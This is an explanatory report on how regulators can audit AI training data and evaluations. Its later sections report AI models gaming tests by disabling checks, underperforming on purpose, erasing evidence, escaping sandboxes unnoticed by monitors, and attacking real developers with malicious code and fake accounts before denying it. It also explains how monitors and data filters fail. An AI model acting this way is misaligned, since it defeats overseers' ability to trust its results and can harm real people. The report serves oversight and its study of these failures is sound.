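The filtering took 80 chips about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. If the cost grew in proportion to the data, filtering a 10-trillion-token corpus would cost about $105,000. An authority could therefore afford to rerun a developer's filter on the delivered corpus to confirm that the developer had applied it. To find what the filter missed, the authority would need a different classifier, and experts to read samples of the documents that only just passed. It should also sample documents in languages that the keyword list does not cover.

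Anthropic tried a similar approach for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that the model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because guessing alone would score 25 per cent:

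(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

Both figures are correct, but a regulator that sees only the percentage reduction could easily overestimate the change. The experiment also showed that a test of the filter itself can be misleading. A large model following written instructions scored higher than the other classifiers on specially written sample documents. But when the researchers used it as a second stage after their chosen classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the samples.

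Filters can also remove passages instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With medical passages removed from its training data, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one 30th of the computing. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

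Researchers disagree about how accurate a filter must be. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes filtering as failing when it finds only half of the harmful examples. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well if it was set to remove more text, though it then removed more harmless material too. A developer's choice of threshold therefore matters as much as its choice of classifier, and a regulator should ask for both.

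### How long a filter's effect lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on the material that the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. That much fine-tuning still takes little compute. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 if suitable data are available.

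Obtaining hazardous material may be the main obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the public dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. The documents a developer has removed would save an attacker much of that work, so an authority that wants to check what a filter removed should inspect them on the developer's premises and not take a copy.

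Maiwald and colleagues experimented on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Data for this fine-tuning are easy to find because most of the relevant sequences are public.

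In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a second defence. In one of every 50 training steps, they trained the model to become worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. With filtering alone, a model with about one billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model. With the extra steps it needed 2.1 million, about 20 times as many, but that is only about 0.01 per cent of the amount of text used in pretraining. These figures are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens partly because the tests differ. Learning to predict medical text is probably easier than learning enough facts to answer questions.

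### Why the data do not settle what a model can do

A hazardous document in the corpus is weak evidence that the model can use it. Anthropic's unfiltered model was trained on weapons-related text but scored less than nine points above guessing. The training software may also have treated the document unusually. In one version of Rathi and Radford's method, the model receives the dangerous passage as context but never learns to produce it. Glarou and Jaggi's method includes hazardous documents in the training data to weaken the model's knowledge. An examiner who finds such material should ask how the training software used it.

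Failing to find hazardous material in training data is also weak evidence that a model lacks the related ability, because a few stray fragments can be enough to teach it. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents with only occasional bits of French, yet people could get some basic French out of it. Cretu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with image models, since current detection tools cannot remove every picture of a child from a dataset. They used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse images, and needed only a few more attempts to get a picture of a child wearing glasses from a filtered model than from an unfiltered one.

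Training on permitted data can also give a model some of the ability that filtering was meant to withhold. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63 per cent of the gap with the unfiltered model as it was before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

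Finally, somebody can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a scientific abstract containing the answer into each prompt, and the filtered models did well. An AI agent with web search can find such text itself. The researchers note that a person could run the same search, so the model may add little in those cases, but it could still help someone who would not understand what they found.

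O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or trying to help with harmful requests. In earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic material were sometimes easier to manipulate. So if a developer says its model is safe because it filtered the data, the authority should ask which ability the filter was meant to prevent. It should test the model with and without relevant documents in the prompt. If the developer publishes the weights, the authority should also test a fine-tuned copy.

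### What "sufficiently representative" requires

From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act will set a standard for the datasets used to develop high-risk systems. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and reflect the places and settings where it is intended to be used.

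The article sets no minimum share for any group, and a provider can meet the standard with several datasets combined, so an authority cannot find a breach just because one dataset has few older patients. But providers must identify any data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The provider's list of gaps is a good first document to request, and an examiner can then check it in four steps.

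The first step is to define the population of use, including equipment and working conditions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a tool that screens for retinopathy, an eye disease. It detected 87 per cent of cases in validation but only 60 to 80 per cent in public clinics in northern India, partly because the cameras used there for routine screening took poorer pictures. A dataset could match the Indian population perfectly by age and sex and still lack pictures of this quality.

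Next, the examiner compares each group's share of the data with its share of the population. If a group makes up 6 per cent of patients but only 2 per cent of the data, that is a reason to look further. The number of records also matters, since 2 per cent of a million may be plenty and 10 per cent of 500 very little. The comparison should cover medical conditions as well as groups of people. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in a 2019 skin-imaging challenge, the best algorithm's accuracy fell from 82.0 to 58.8 per cent on images closer to those in real clinics. It did especially badly on diagnoses that were absent from its training data.

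The examiner then checks the labels. If doctors have tended to overlook a disease in women, a model that copies their mistakes will score well against their diagnoses. Independent doctors can reassess a random sample from each group to find out whether the labels are equally accurate. The examiner also has to check how the provider assigned people to groups.

The last step is to measure the system's errors in each group, and many test sets are too small for this.

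### How many cases each group needs

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, at 95 per cent confidence, an examiner needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. For an error rate of 5 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, that is

n = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

A test set of 20,000 cases sounds large, but a group that makes up 2 per cent of it has only 400. The margin is then

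1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021,

or about two percentage points either way. If the system is wrong for 7 per cent of this group and 5 per cent of everyone else, the difference is within the range of chance. To get 1,825 cases by enlarging the whole test set, the provider would need more than 91,000. It is much cheaper to collect another 1,425 from the group itself.

A regulator can learn almost nothing about such a group from the overall score. If the system were wrong for 20 per cent of the group and 5 per cent of everyone else, the overall error rate would be 5.3 per cent. The overall rate could be 5 per cent even if the system were wrong for every member of the group, because the group would account for only two of the five percentage points.

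Some error rates have to be measured on even fewer cases. If a tenth of the 400 patients have the disease, the examiner has only 40 cases for measuring how often the system misses it. Two missed cases out of 40 is 5 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 17 per cent. Separate figures for older women or for one hospital would be based on fewer cases still.

The examiner should also apply the same decision threshold to everybody, if that is how the product works. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes an evaluation in which researchers set one threshold so that the system wrongly flagged 20 per cent of unaffected patients overall. They then computed for each group

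J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

For fluid around the lungs, the result for Black patients was between 10.7 and 11.6 per cent below the average across groups.

A recent medical test set had too few patients from some racial groups to measure reliably how well models worked for them. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* examined competition entries on chest X-rays from 814 patients, divided into 19 demographic groups. Only two patients were American Indian or Alaska Native, and three were Pacific Islanders. The researchers left both groups out of the bias analysis. There were 31 Asian patients, and even if a model had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate for Asian patients could still plausibly be about 9 per cent.

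Anyone who compares many groups will find some differences by chance. With 17 independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 58 per cent. The authority should therefore choose the most important groups in advance and confirm any difference on new cases.

A regulator can rarely rely on published evidence to find gaps in coverage. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 14 per cent gave results by sex, age, or race or ethnicity. A similar review of products approved in Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, found none that gave results by age, sex or ethnicity.

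### When nobody recorded the groups

An examiner cannot compare groups if the data do not record who belongs to them. In the pneumonia test set, 23 patients had no recorded race, while the two smallest racial groups had five patients between them. The researchers excluded the 23 patients from the comparisons by race. If some of them belonged to the smallest groups, the comparisons left out evidence about those groups.

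Guessing the missing labels can make the problem worse. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported on its audits of AI hiring tools. Some providers had inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their applications, or even just their names. The ICO found these guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively, and told the providers to collect accurate information from candidates instead. Bias monitoring was also weak for characteristics other than gender, ethnicity and age, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

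A small error rate in guessing does most damage to small groups. Suppose again that 400 of 20,000 people belong to a group, and that the system is wrong for 10 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. The software that guesses membership recognises all 400 but wrongly adds 2 per cent of the others, or 392 people. The measured error rate for the supposed group is then

(400 × 0.10 + 392 × 0.05) / 792 ≈ 7.5 per cent.

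The software guesses correctly for 98 per cent of people, yet it hides half of the real difference.

Providers often say that privacy law prevents them from collecting such information. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only with safeguards and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Providers can also test the system on volunteers who state their own group. Volunteers may differ from ordinary applicants, but a provider can recruit enough people from each group to get a useful margin of error.

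### Gaps in evaluation sets

Developers' tests of general-purpose models may also fail to cover everything the developers claim. Article 10 does not apply to those models as such, so the authority has to compare the tests with the developer's own claims. The authority can list the risks the developer claims to have tested, break each one down by language, access to tools, task length and type of misuse, and count the test tasks in each combination.

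Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, and cites 500 tasks without a single harmful answer. If these were a random sample of all relevant requests, a harmful-answer rate above about 0.6 per cent would be unlikely. Sorting the tasks gives a different picture:

| Type of task | Tasks run | Highest rate of harmful answers still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| English, short questions, no tools | 430 | 0.7% |
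| English, short questions, web search | 40 | 7% |
| English, long tasks with several tools | 20 | 14% |
| Other languages, no tools | 10 | 26% |
| Other languages, with tools | 0 | No limit |

A regulator can further divide the tasks by type of misuse. If all 430 short questions ask for facts, none of them tests whether the model would help someone fix a failed experiment. Running one task ten times does not fill these gaps, because it still covers only one situation.

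The developer may rightly say that nobody can test every combination, but it needs evidence to claim that a model that refuses in English will probably refuse in Polish. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did badly on questions about biological threats when given no documents and well when given them, so a result without tools may not hold for a model with web search. The authority can choose a few of the untested combinations at random and ask for 60 new tasks in each. If the model gives no harmful answers in a combination, its rate of harmful answers there is unlikely to be above 5 per cent.

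The examiner should also read a sample of the tasks, because some may not measure what their labels suggest. The public test that O'Brien and colleagues used for biological threats consists of multiple-choice questions, so it does not measure whether a model can use tools or interpret images. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868 questions.

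## Finding reward hacking in evaluation records

A model can also earn a high score by exploiting a fault in the test. In one programming task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that set off a check in the software. The model disabled the check and left the bug in place. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched transcripts of its past evaluations and found this case and others in which o4-mini passed by removing checks.

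If a model passes a task by disabling the check instead of fixing the bug, the results file still lists the task as solved. Collecting more scores doesn't reveal this, because each one records only the grader's result. The transcript contains the edit that disabled the check, so anyone who reads it can see how the model passed.

Some undeserved passes are the result of poor work rather than reward hacking. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an agent whose code for real software projects often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. A regulator should count these cases separately from hacking, because a stricter test is enough to deal with poor work, while hacking also raises doubts about what the model does when nobody checks.

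### What to ask for

For each evaluation that a developer relies on, the authority should request:

- every attempt at every task, including failed, interrupted and discarded runs, with the reason for discarding them
- the task files, the exact instructions and the intended solution, if there is one
- the grader's code or, if a model does the grading, its version and instructions
- all tool outputs, and network logs if the model had internet access
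- the model's reasoning as the developer stores it, and not a summary
- the settings, including the model version, the tools, the token limit and which safeguards were switched off
- the environments and graders used in training, with a sample of the attempts made in them

Discarded runs matter because a developer can repeat an evaluation and report only the best run. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks. Its score will vary by about 8 points from run to run, and the best of ten runs will average about 62 per cent. Charnock and colleagues list this kind of selective reporting among the problems that outside access can prevent. In a safety test, a developer could instead discard the runs in which the model did something harmful.

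Settings can change a result just as much. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access, and CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

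The log should come from software the model cannot alter. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a test in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it reached its answer.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting the AI Act's duties, requires much less. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to include in their model reports at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and to supply more if the AI Office asks. Five random samples will include no hacks about 40 per cent of the time if one attempt in six is a hack, and about 95 per cent of the time if one in a hundred is. Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like, but the AI Office should use its right to ask for more if it wants to know about hacking. It should also ask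 for the grader, because a sample of inputs and outputs may not include it.

### Reading the grader

It makes sense to start with the grader, because it is usually much shorter than the transcripts and one flaw in it can affect every attempt at a task. The examiner writes down what the grader actually measures, then looks for ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

In one task from CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, the model had to use a known software vulnerability to send a server into an endless loop. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with a continuous stream of random data, which took no knowledge of the vulnerability. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few tasks among the 15 in its version of the test, so fixing a handful of graders would have removed much of the problem.

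The examiner should also try to cheat the grader. A sound grader accepts the intended solution and rejects an empty answer, an answer with the expected values typed in, and one that switches off the tests. If the grader is a language model, the examiner can give it answers that people have already marked, including wrong ones written to sound convincing.

The next question is what the model could reach from inside the test. CAISI found that agents had obtained the answer to one task in Cybench, another hacking test, from a configuration file left accessible. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the scoring software restores the original test files before grading, so editing those files did not raise a model's score.

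An inspection of this kind finds opportunities to cheat. Whether the model took them is a matter for the transcripts.

### Searching and screening the transcripts

Many hacks leave recognisable commands in the records. An examiner can search for edits to test files, reads of the project's later history, downloads from the site that hosts the code, and web searches for the name of the task. These searches take almost no effort, but they produce many false alarms because programmers also edit test files for good reasons. They also miss any trick that nobody has thought to look for.

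A language model can then review records that are too hard to judge by search. CAISI has published advice based on its own tool. CAISI first instructed reviewer models to flag too much, such as every internet search, then had people read the flagged cases and refine the rules. It used several reviewer models and examined the cases where they disagreed. The reviewers were much more reliable on hacking tasks when CAISI gave them the intended solution. They also needed information on whether the evaluated model had passed, which was difficult for them to determine from the transcript.

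In November 2025 METR used such a screener, based on GPT-5, to check 385 attempts by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The screener flagged 27, and people confirmed 14 of them as hacks. It had earlier caught 95 per cent of a set of known hacks by other models. That figure is weak evidence of how well it catches new kinds of hack, so people should also read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

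The method can handle very large collections. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. If those averaged 45,000 tokens, like the agent records described earlier, Claude had to read about 414 billion tokens. That would take 17 hours at the higher of the two rates that OpenAI allowed the Hugging Face investigators.

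The large search found no further incidents of similar severity, but an earlier, smaller search had missed an incident. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. That set contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic found only after it began assembling transcripts for METR. An authority should therefore define the collection by something it can verify, such as all runs between two dates, rather than by the developer's belief about which runs matter.

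### Correcting the score

Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks, a score of 60 per cent. Reviewers read 100 of the passes, chosen at random, and find 27 hacks. If P is the number of passes, N the number of tasks and h the share of passes that are hacks, the corrected score is

P(1 − h) / N = 300 × 0.73 / 500 ≈ 44 per cent.

The reviewers found 27 hacks in a sample of 100 passes, so the true share is plausibly between 19 and 37 per cent, which puts the corrected score between about 38 and 49 per cent. The range is actually a little narrower because the reviewers read a third of all the passes. If the developer had claimed a score above 50 per cent, this evidence would be enough to reject the claim.

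A screener can narrow the range. Say it flags 90 of the 300 passes, and people read all 90 and confirm 70 hacks. They also read 60 of the 210 unflagged passes and find two. Scaling up those two gives about seven hacks among the unflagged passes, or 77 in total:

(300 − 77) / 500 ≈ 45 per cent.

Reading 50 more transcripts has narrowed the plausible range to about 41 to 46 per cent, less than half its previous width. The authority needs the sample of unflagged passes because it would otherwise have to assume that the screener had missed nothing.

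These calculations count every hack as a failure. Doing so is right when the developer uses the score to show competence, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. In the first example, leaving out the estimated 81 hacked tasks gives a score of 219 out of 419, or 52 per cent.

The choice can matter far more than that. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reports three answers:

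| Treatment of hacked attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure reliably |

Leaving out the hacked attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

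If a test measures a dangerous ability, a regulator should not be reassured by a low score that has been corrected for reward hacking. It should have the developer repair the tasks and run them again. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored far higher on SWE-Bench Pro without access to the known fixes than it did when the passes it had looked up were discarded.

### How often models cheat

Published rates vary so much that no single figure is useful as a general allowance for hacking.

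| Test | Model | Attempts | Hacks found | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3 | 498 | 2 passes using later versions of the code | CAISI |
| SWE-bench Verified | o4-mini | 498 | 5 passes that satisfied the tests without a real fix | CAISI |
| HCAST and RE-Bench, two sets of software and AI research tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 385 | 14 | METR |
| SWE-Bench Pro, with internet access | Claude Opus 4.8 | 731 | 63% of passes | Jain |

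The reviewers' results vary partly because they used different definitions and tools, and CAISI warns that its own tool may have missed cases. But some of the variation reflects real differences between models and tasks. On Cybench, the only models CAISI found successfully searching for published solutions were GPT-5 and o3, which were among the most capable it checked. A model is also more likely to look for a way to avoid doing a task as intended when the task is hard and the answer is accessible.

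Even a low rate of reward hacking can distort a result. The 14 hacks by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were about 4 per cent of its attempts, but marking them as failures cut its estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Successes on long tasks are rare and heavily affect that estimate, so a few false ones can change it substantially.

CAISI found that failed attempts at hacking were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models it checked for this on Cybench had tried at least once to guess the secret answer without solving the task, and none succeeded. Failed attempts never affect a score, but they are evidence of what the model will try, and a regulator that asks only for passing transcripts will not see them.

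The benchmark ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats, which avoids most of the argument over what counts as a hack. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one altered version of SWE-bench. Language models that screened the transcripts caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the longer SWE-bench tasks, where the models being tested often gave a plausible reason for what they had done. The SWE-bench range is well below the 95 per cent METR measured, which is a good reason to test any screener on transcripts like those under review.

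The 76 per cent rate applies when cheating is the only way to pass, so it can't be used to correct an ordinary score. But an authority can use the same method by altering a few of a developer's own tasks so that the model can pass only by cheating, then running the model on them.

### Why the training environments matter

A model that finds a flaw in a training environment earns rewards for exploiting it, and may do so routinely by the end of the run.

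Experiments that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggest that learning to cheat on programming tasks can make a model behave worse in other ways. The researchers taught a pretrained model about some ways of cheating on these tasks, mostly by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments from Claude's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at the same point in training it began to do worse on tests unrelated to cheating at programming. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so.

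The researchers think the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding the cheating strengthened the other conduct too. They tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It kept cheating, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

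The researchers made hacking unusually likely by choosing weak environments and supplying the tricks, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in commercial training. It is still a reason for an authority to examine training environments even when a developer's evaluations show no problems. The authority should also request the instructions used in training, because the same hack had very different effects depending on what the model had been told.

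An examiner doesn't need to read every training attempt. If training has made a hack common, it should appear in high-scoring attempts from late in training. One such attempt from each of 10,000 environments comes to 450 million tokens at the average length used above. A language model could screen these for about $1,350, assuming a price of $3 per million tokens. The sample should also include attempts from just before each change to a grader, because developers often change a grader after discovering a hack, and the model may already have learned the hack by then.

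### Unclear rules and honest shortcuts

Some apparent hacks don't break any rule the model had seen. CAISI's original instructions for CVE-Bench did not tell models that they had to use the specified vulnerability, so a model that flooded the server instead had not broken any rule. Other instructions were too strict. They banned looking up any additional information, though CAISI considered it reasonable for a model to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. CAISI revised the instructions on both points, and its reviewers then raised fewer false alarms.

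*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent experiment, reports that o3 cheated in all ten attempts at one task, as judged by another model. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but an instruction that said more about the situation cut the number to three. METR also believes that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. A hacking rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and a developer that quotes a rate should have to supply the instructions too.

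Two people should judge each suspected hack separately, with the instructions in front of them, and put real disagreements in a separate category. If nine of the 27 hacks in the worked example were disputed, the corrected score would be 44 per cent if those nine were counted as hacks and 49 per cent if they were not. Publishing both figures is more honest than settling the disputes by majority vote, and it lets the developer contest the nine cases without delaying the rest.

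### Models that recognise tests

METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could recognise its tasks relatively easily, so the model could have underperformed on purpose. METR looked for signs of this in the reasoning in 81 transcripts, reading 30 by hand and screening the rest with a monitor. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier trial, it had missed about a fifth of the artificial examples. METR drew no confident conclusion because the sample was so small.

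METR's judgement also relied on OpenAI's statement that it had not directly trained the model to hide or disguise such reasoning. METR had to take this on trust, but a regulator with access to the training graders could check it by looking for any that took the model's reasoning as input and lowered the reward because of its content.

That check becomes more important as visible cheating declines. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard software. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that notices open misconduct would probably notice worse misconduct too. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. If a later model cheated much less, METR would have to ask whether it had learned to behave or to avoid detection. METR says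 that a conventional test before release cannot determine which, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Reviewers often rely on the model's visible reasoning to tell a deliberate hack from a mistake. In 2025 this worked well for complicated behaviour. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, and found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it.

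Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. A reward hack that takes less thought than this could leave no trace in a model's written reasoning.

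Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models omit a topic without being told to.

A third experiment is relevant to transcripts that contain actions but no reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. AISI tested a prerelease version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly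 all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An authority can still treat a hack in a transcript as evidence that the model cheated, but it should treat innocent-looking reasoning as only weak evidence that the model did not cheat. It should judge mainly by what the model did to the files, tests and network.

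### Replaying the July 2026 incident

AISI's testing produced the best example of what a reader can't determine from a transcript. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents taking a hacking test had begun acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122, across several models. Nine were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

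The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When another user identified the code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and replaced it with a new version, claiming to have fixed an accident (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. AISI discovered this activity through network monitoring before anyone had reviewed the transcripts, which is why the list above includes network logs.

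In the transcripts, the model reasoned about whether its surroundings were real and at one point concluded that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. Taken at face value, this suggests a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction would fix. The same text could equally be a justification for something the model was going to do anyway.

Replays can help to separate them. An experimenter can change one fact and see whether the behaviour changes, or ask the model what it believes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave did not support that conclusion. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would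 harm real people. A sincere belief that nobody real was involved cannot easily explain those attacks.

The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The same advice applies to a developer that dismisses a bad transcript by arguing that the model had identified the situation as a test.

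In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A replay cannot settle the question if the model recognises it as a replay.

Replays also take many runs. If a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs, an examiner who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 10 per cent needs about 200 runs with the original instructions and another 200 with the changed ones. The examiner also needs the same model version, task files, grader and settings. The Hugging Face investigators could not rerun their test because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved. An authority's order to preserve records after an incident should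 therefore name the model's weights and the test environment as well as the transcripts.

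## What summaries and tests of the model can replace

A regulator may have to work without any dataset. The European Commission's clearest powers over general-purpose models cover documents and access to the model. Outsiders usually have only a published summary and a chatbot they can question.

### What the EU's public summary contains

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, even if it gives the model away. The form is fixed by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers all stages of training and asks for the languages in the data, the date when collection ended, and the steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. How much a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from:

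| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links | Names of the others, if it describes them |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and of what type | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public | Other names, if it describes the content |
| Its own web crawling | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | The other 90 per cent of domains |
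| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services | The amount |
| Model-generated data | Names of the generating models on the market, and a description of any others | The prompts and outputs |

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Providers can leave out a lot under these thresholds. A public dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of the same type that the provider used, so a provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text does not have to name a dataset of 300 billion tokens. Providers report total size only in broad bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The list of domains covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that took all its web text from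 there does not have to list any websites.

A completed summary can still show whether a developer trained on its users' conversations, whether it licensed any data, and which other models generated training examples. Knowing those models helps an examiner decide where to look for traits the developer's model may have inherited from them. The end date of data collection can rule out contamination by a test written later, although a new test may reuse older material, as SWE-bench Verified did.

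A summary cannot show that a test question or a poisoned document was in the data. A small website that an attacker controls will probably fall in the undisclosed 90 per cent, and even a listed domain might have supplied only harmless pages. The template also does not require the exact mix of sources, so a provider can list Maltese among its languages whether it has a billion Maltese documents or a hundred.

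The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission rules out checking whether particular works were in the training data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a website missing from the list.

### How complete the published summaries are

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 checks for these summaries. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, weights the scores by importance, and combines them into two grades. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade covers how easily people can find, understand and act on the information.

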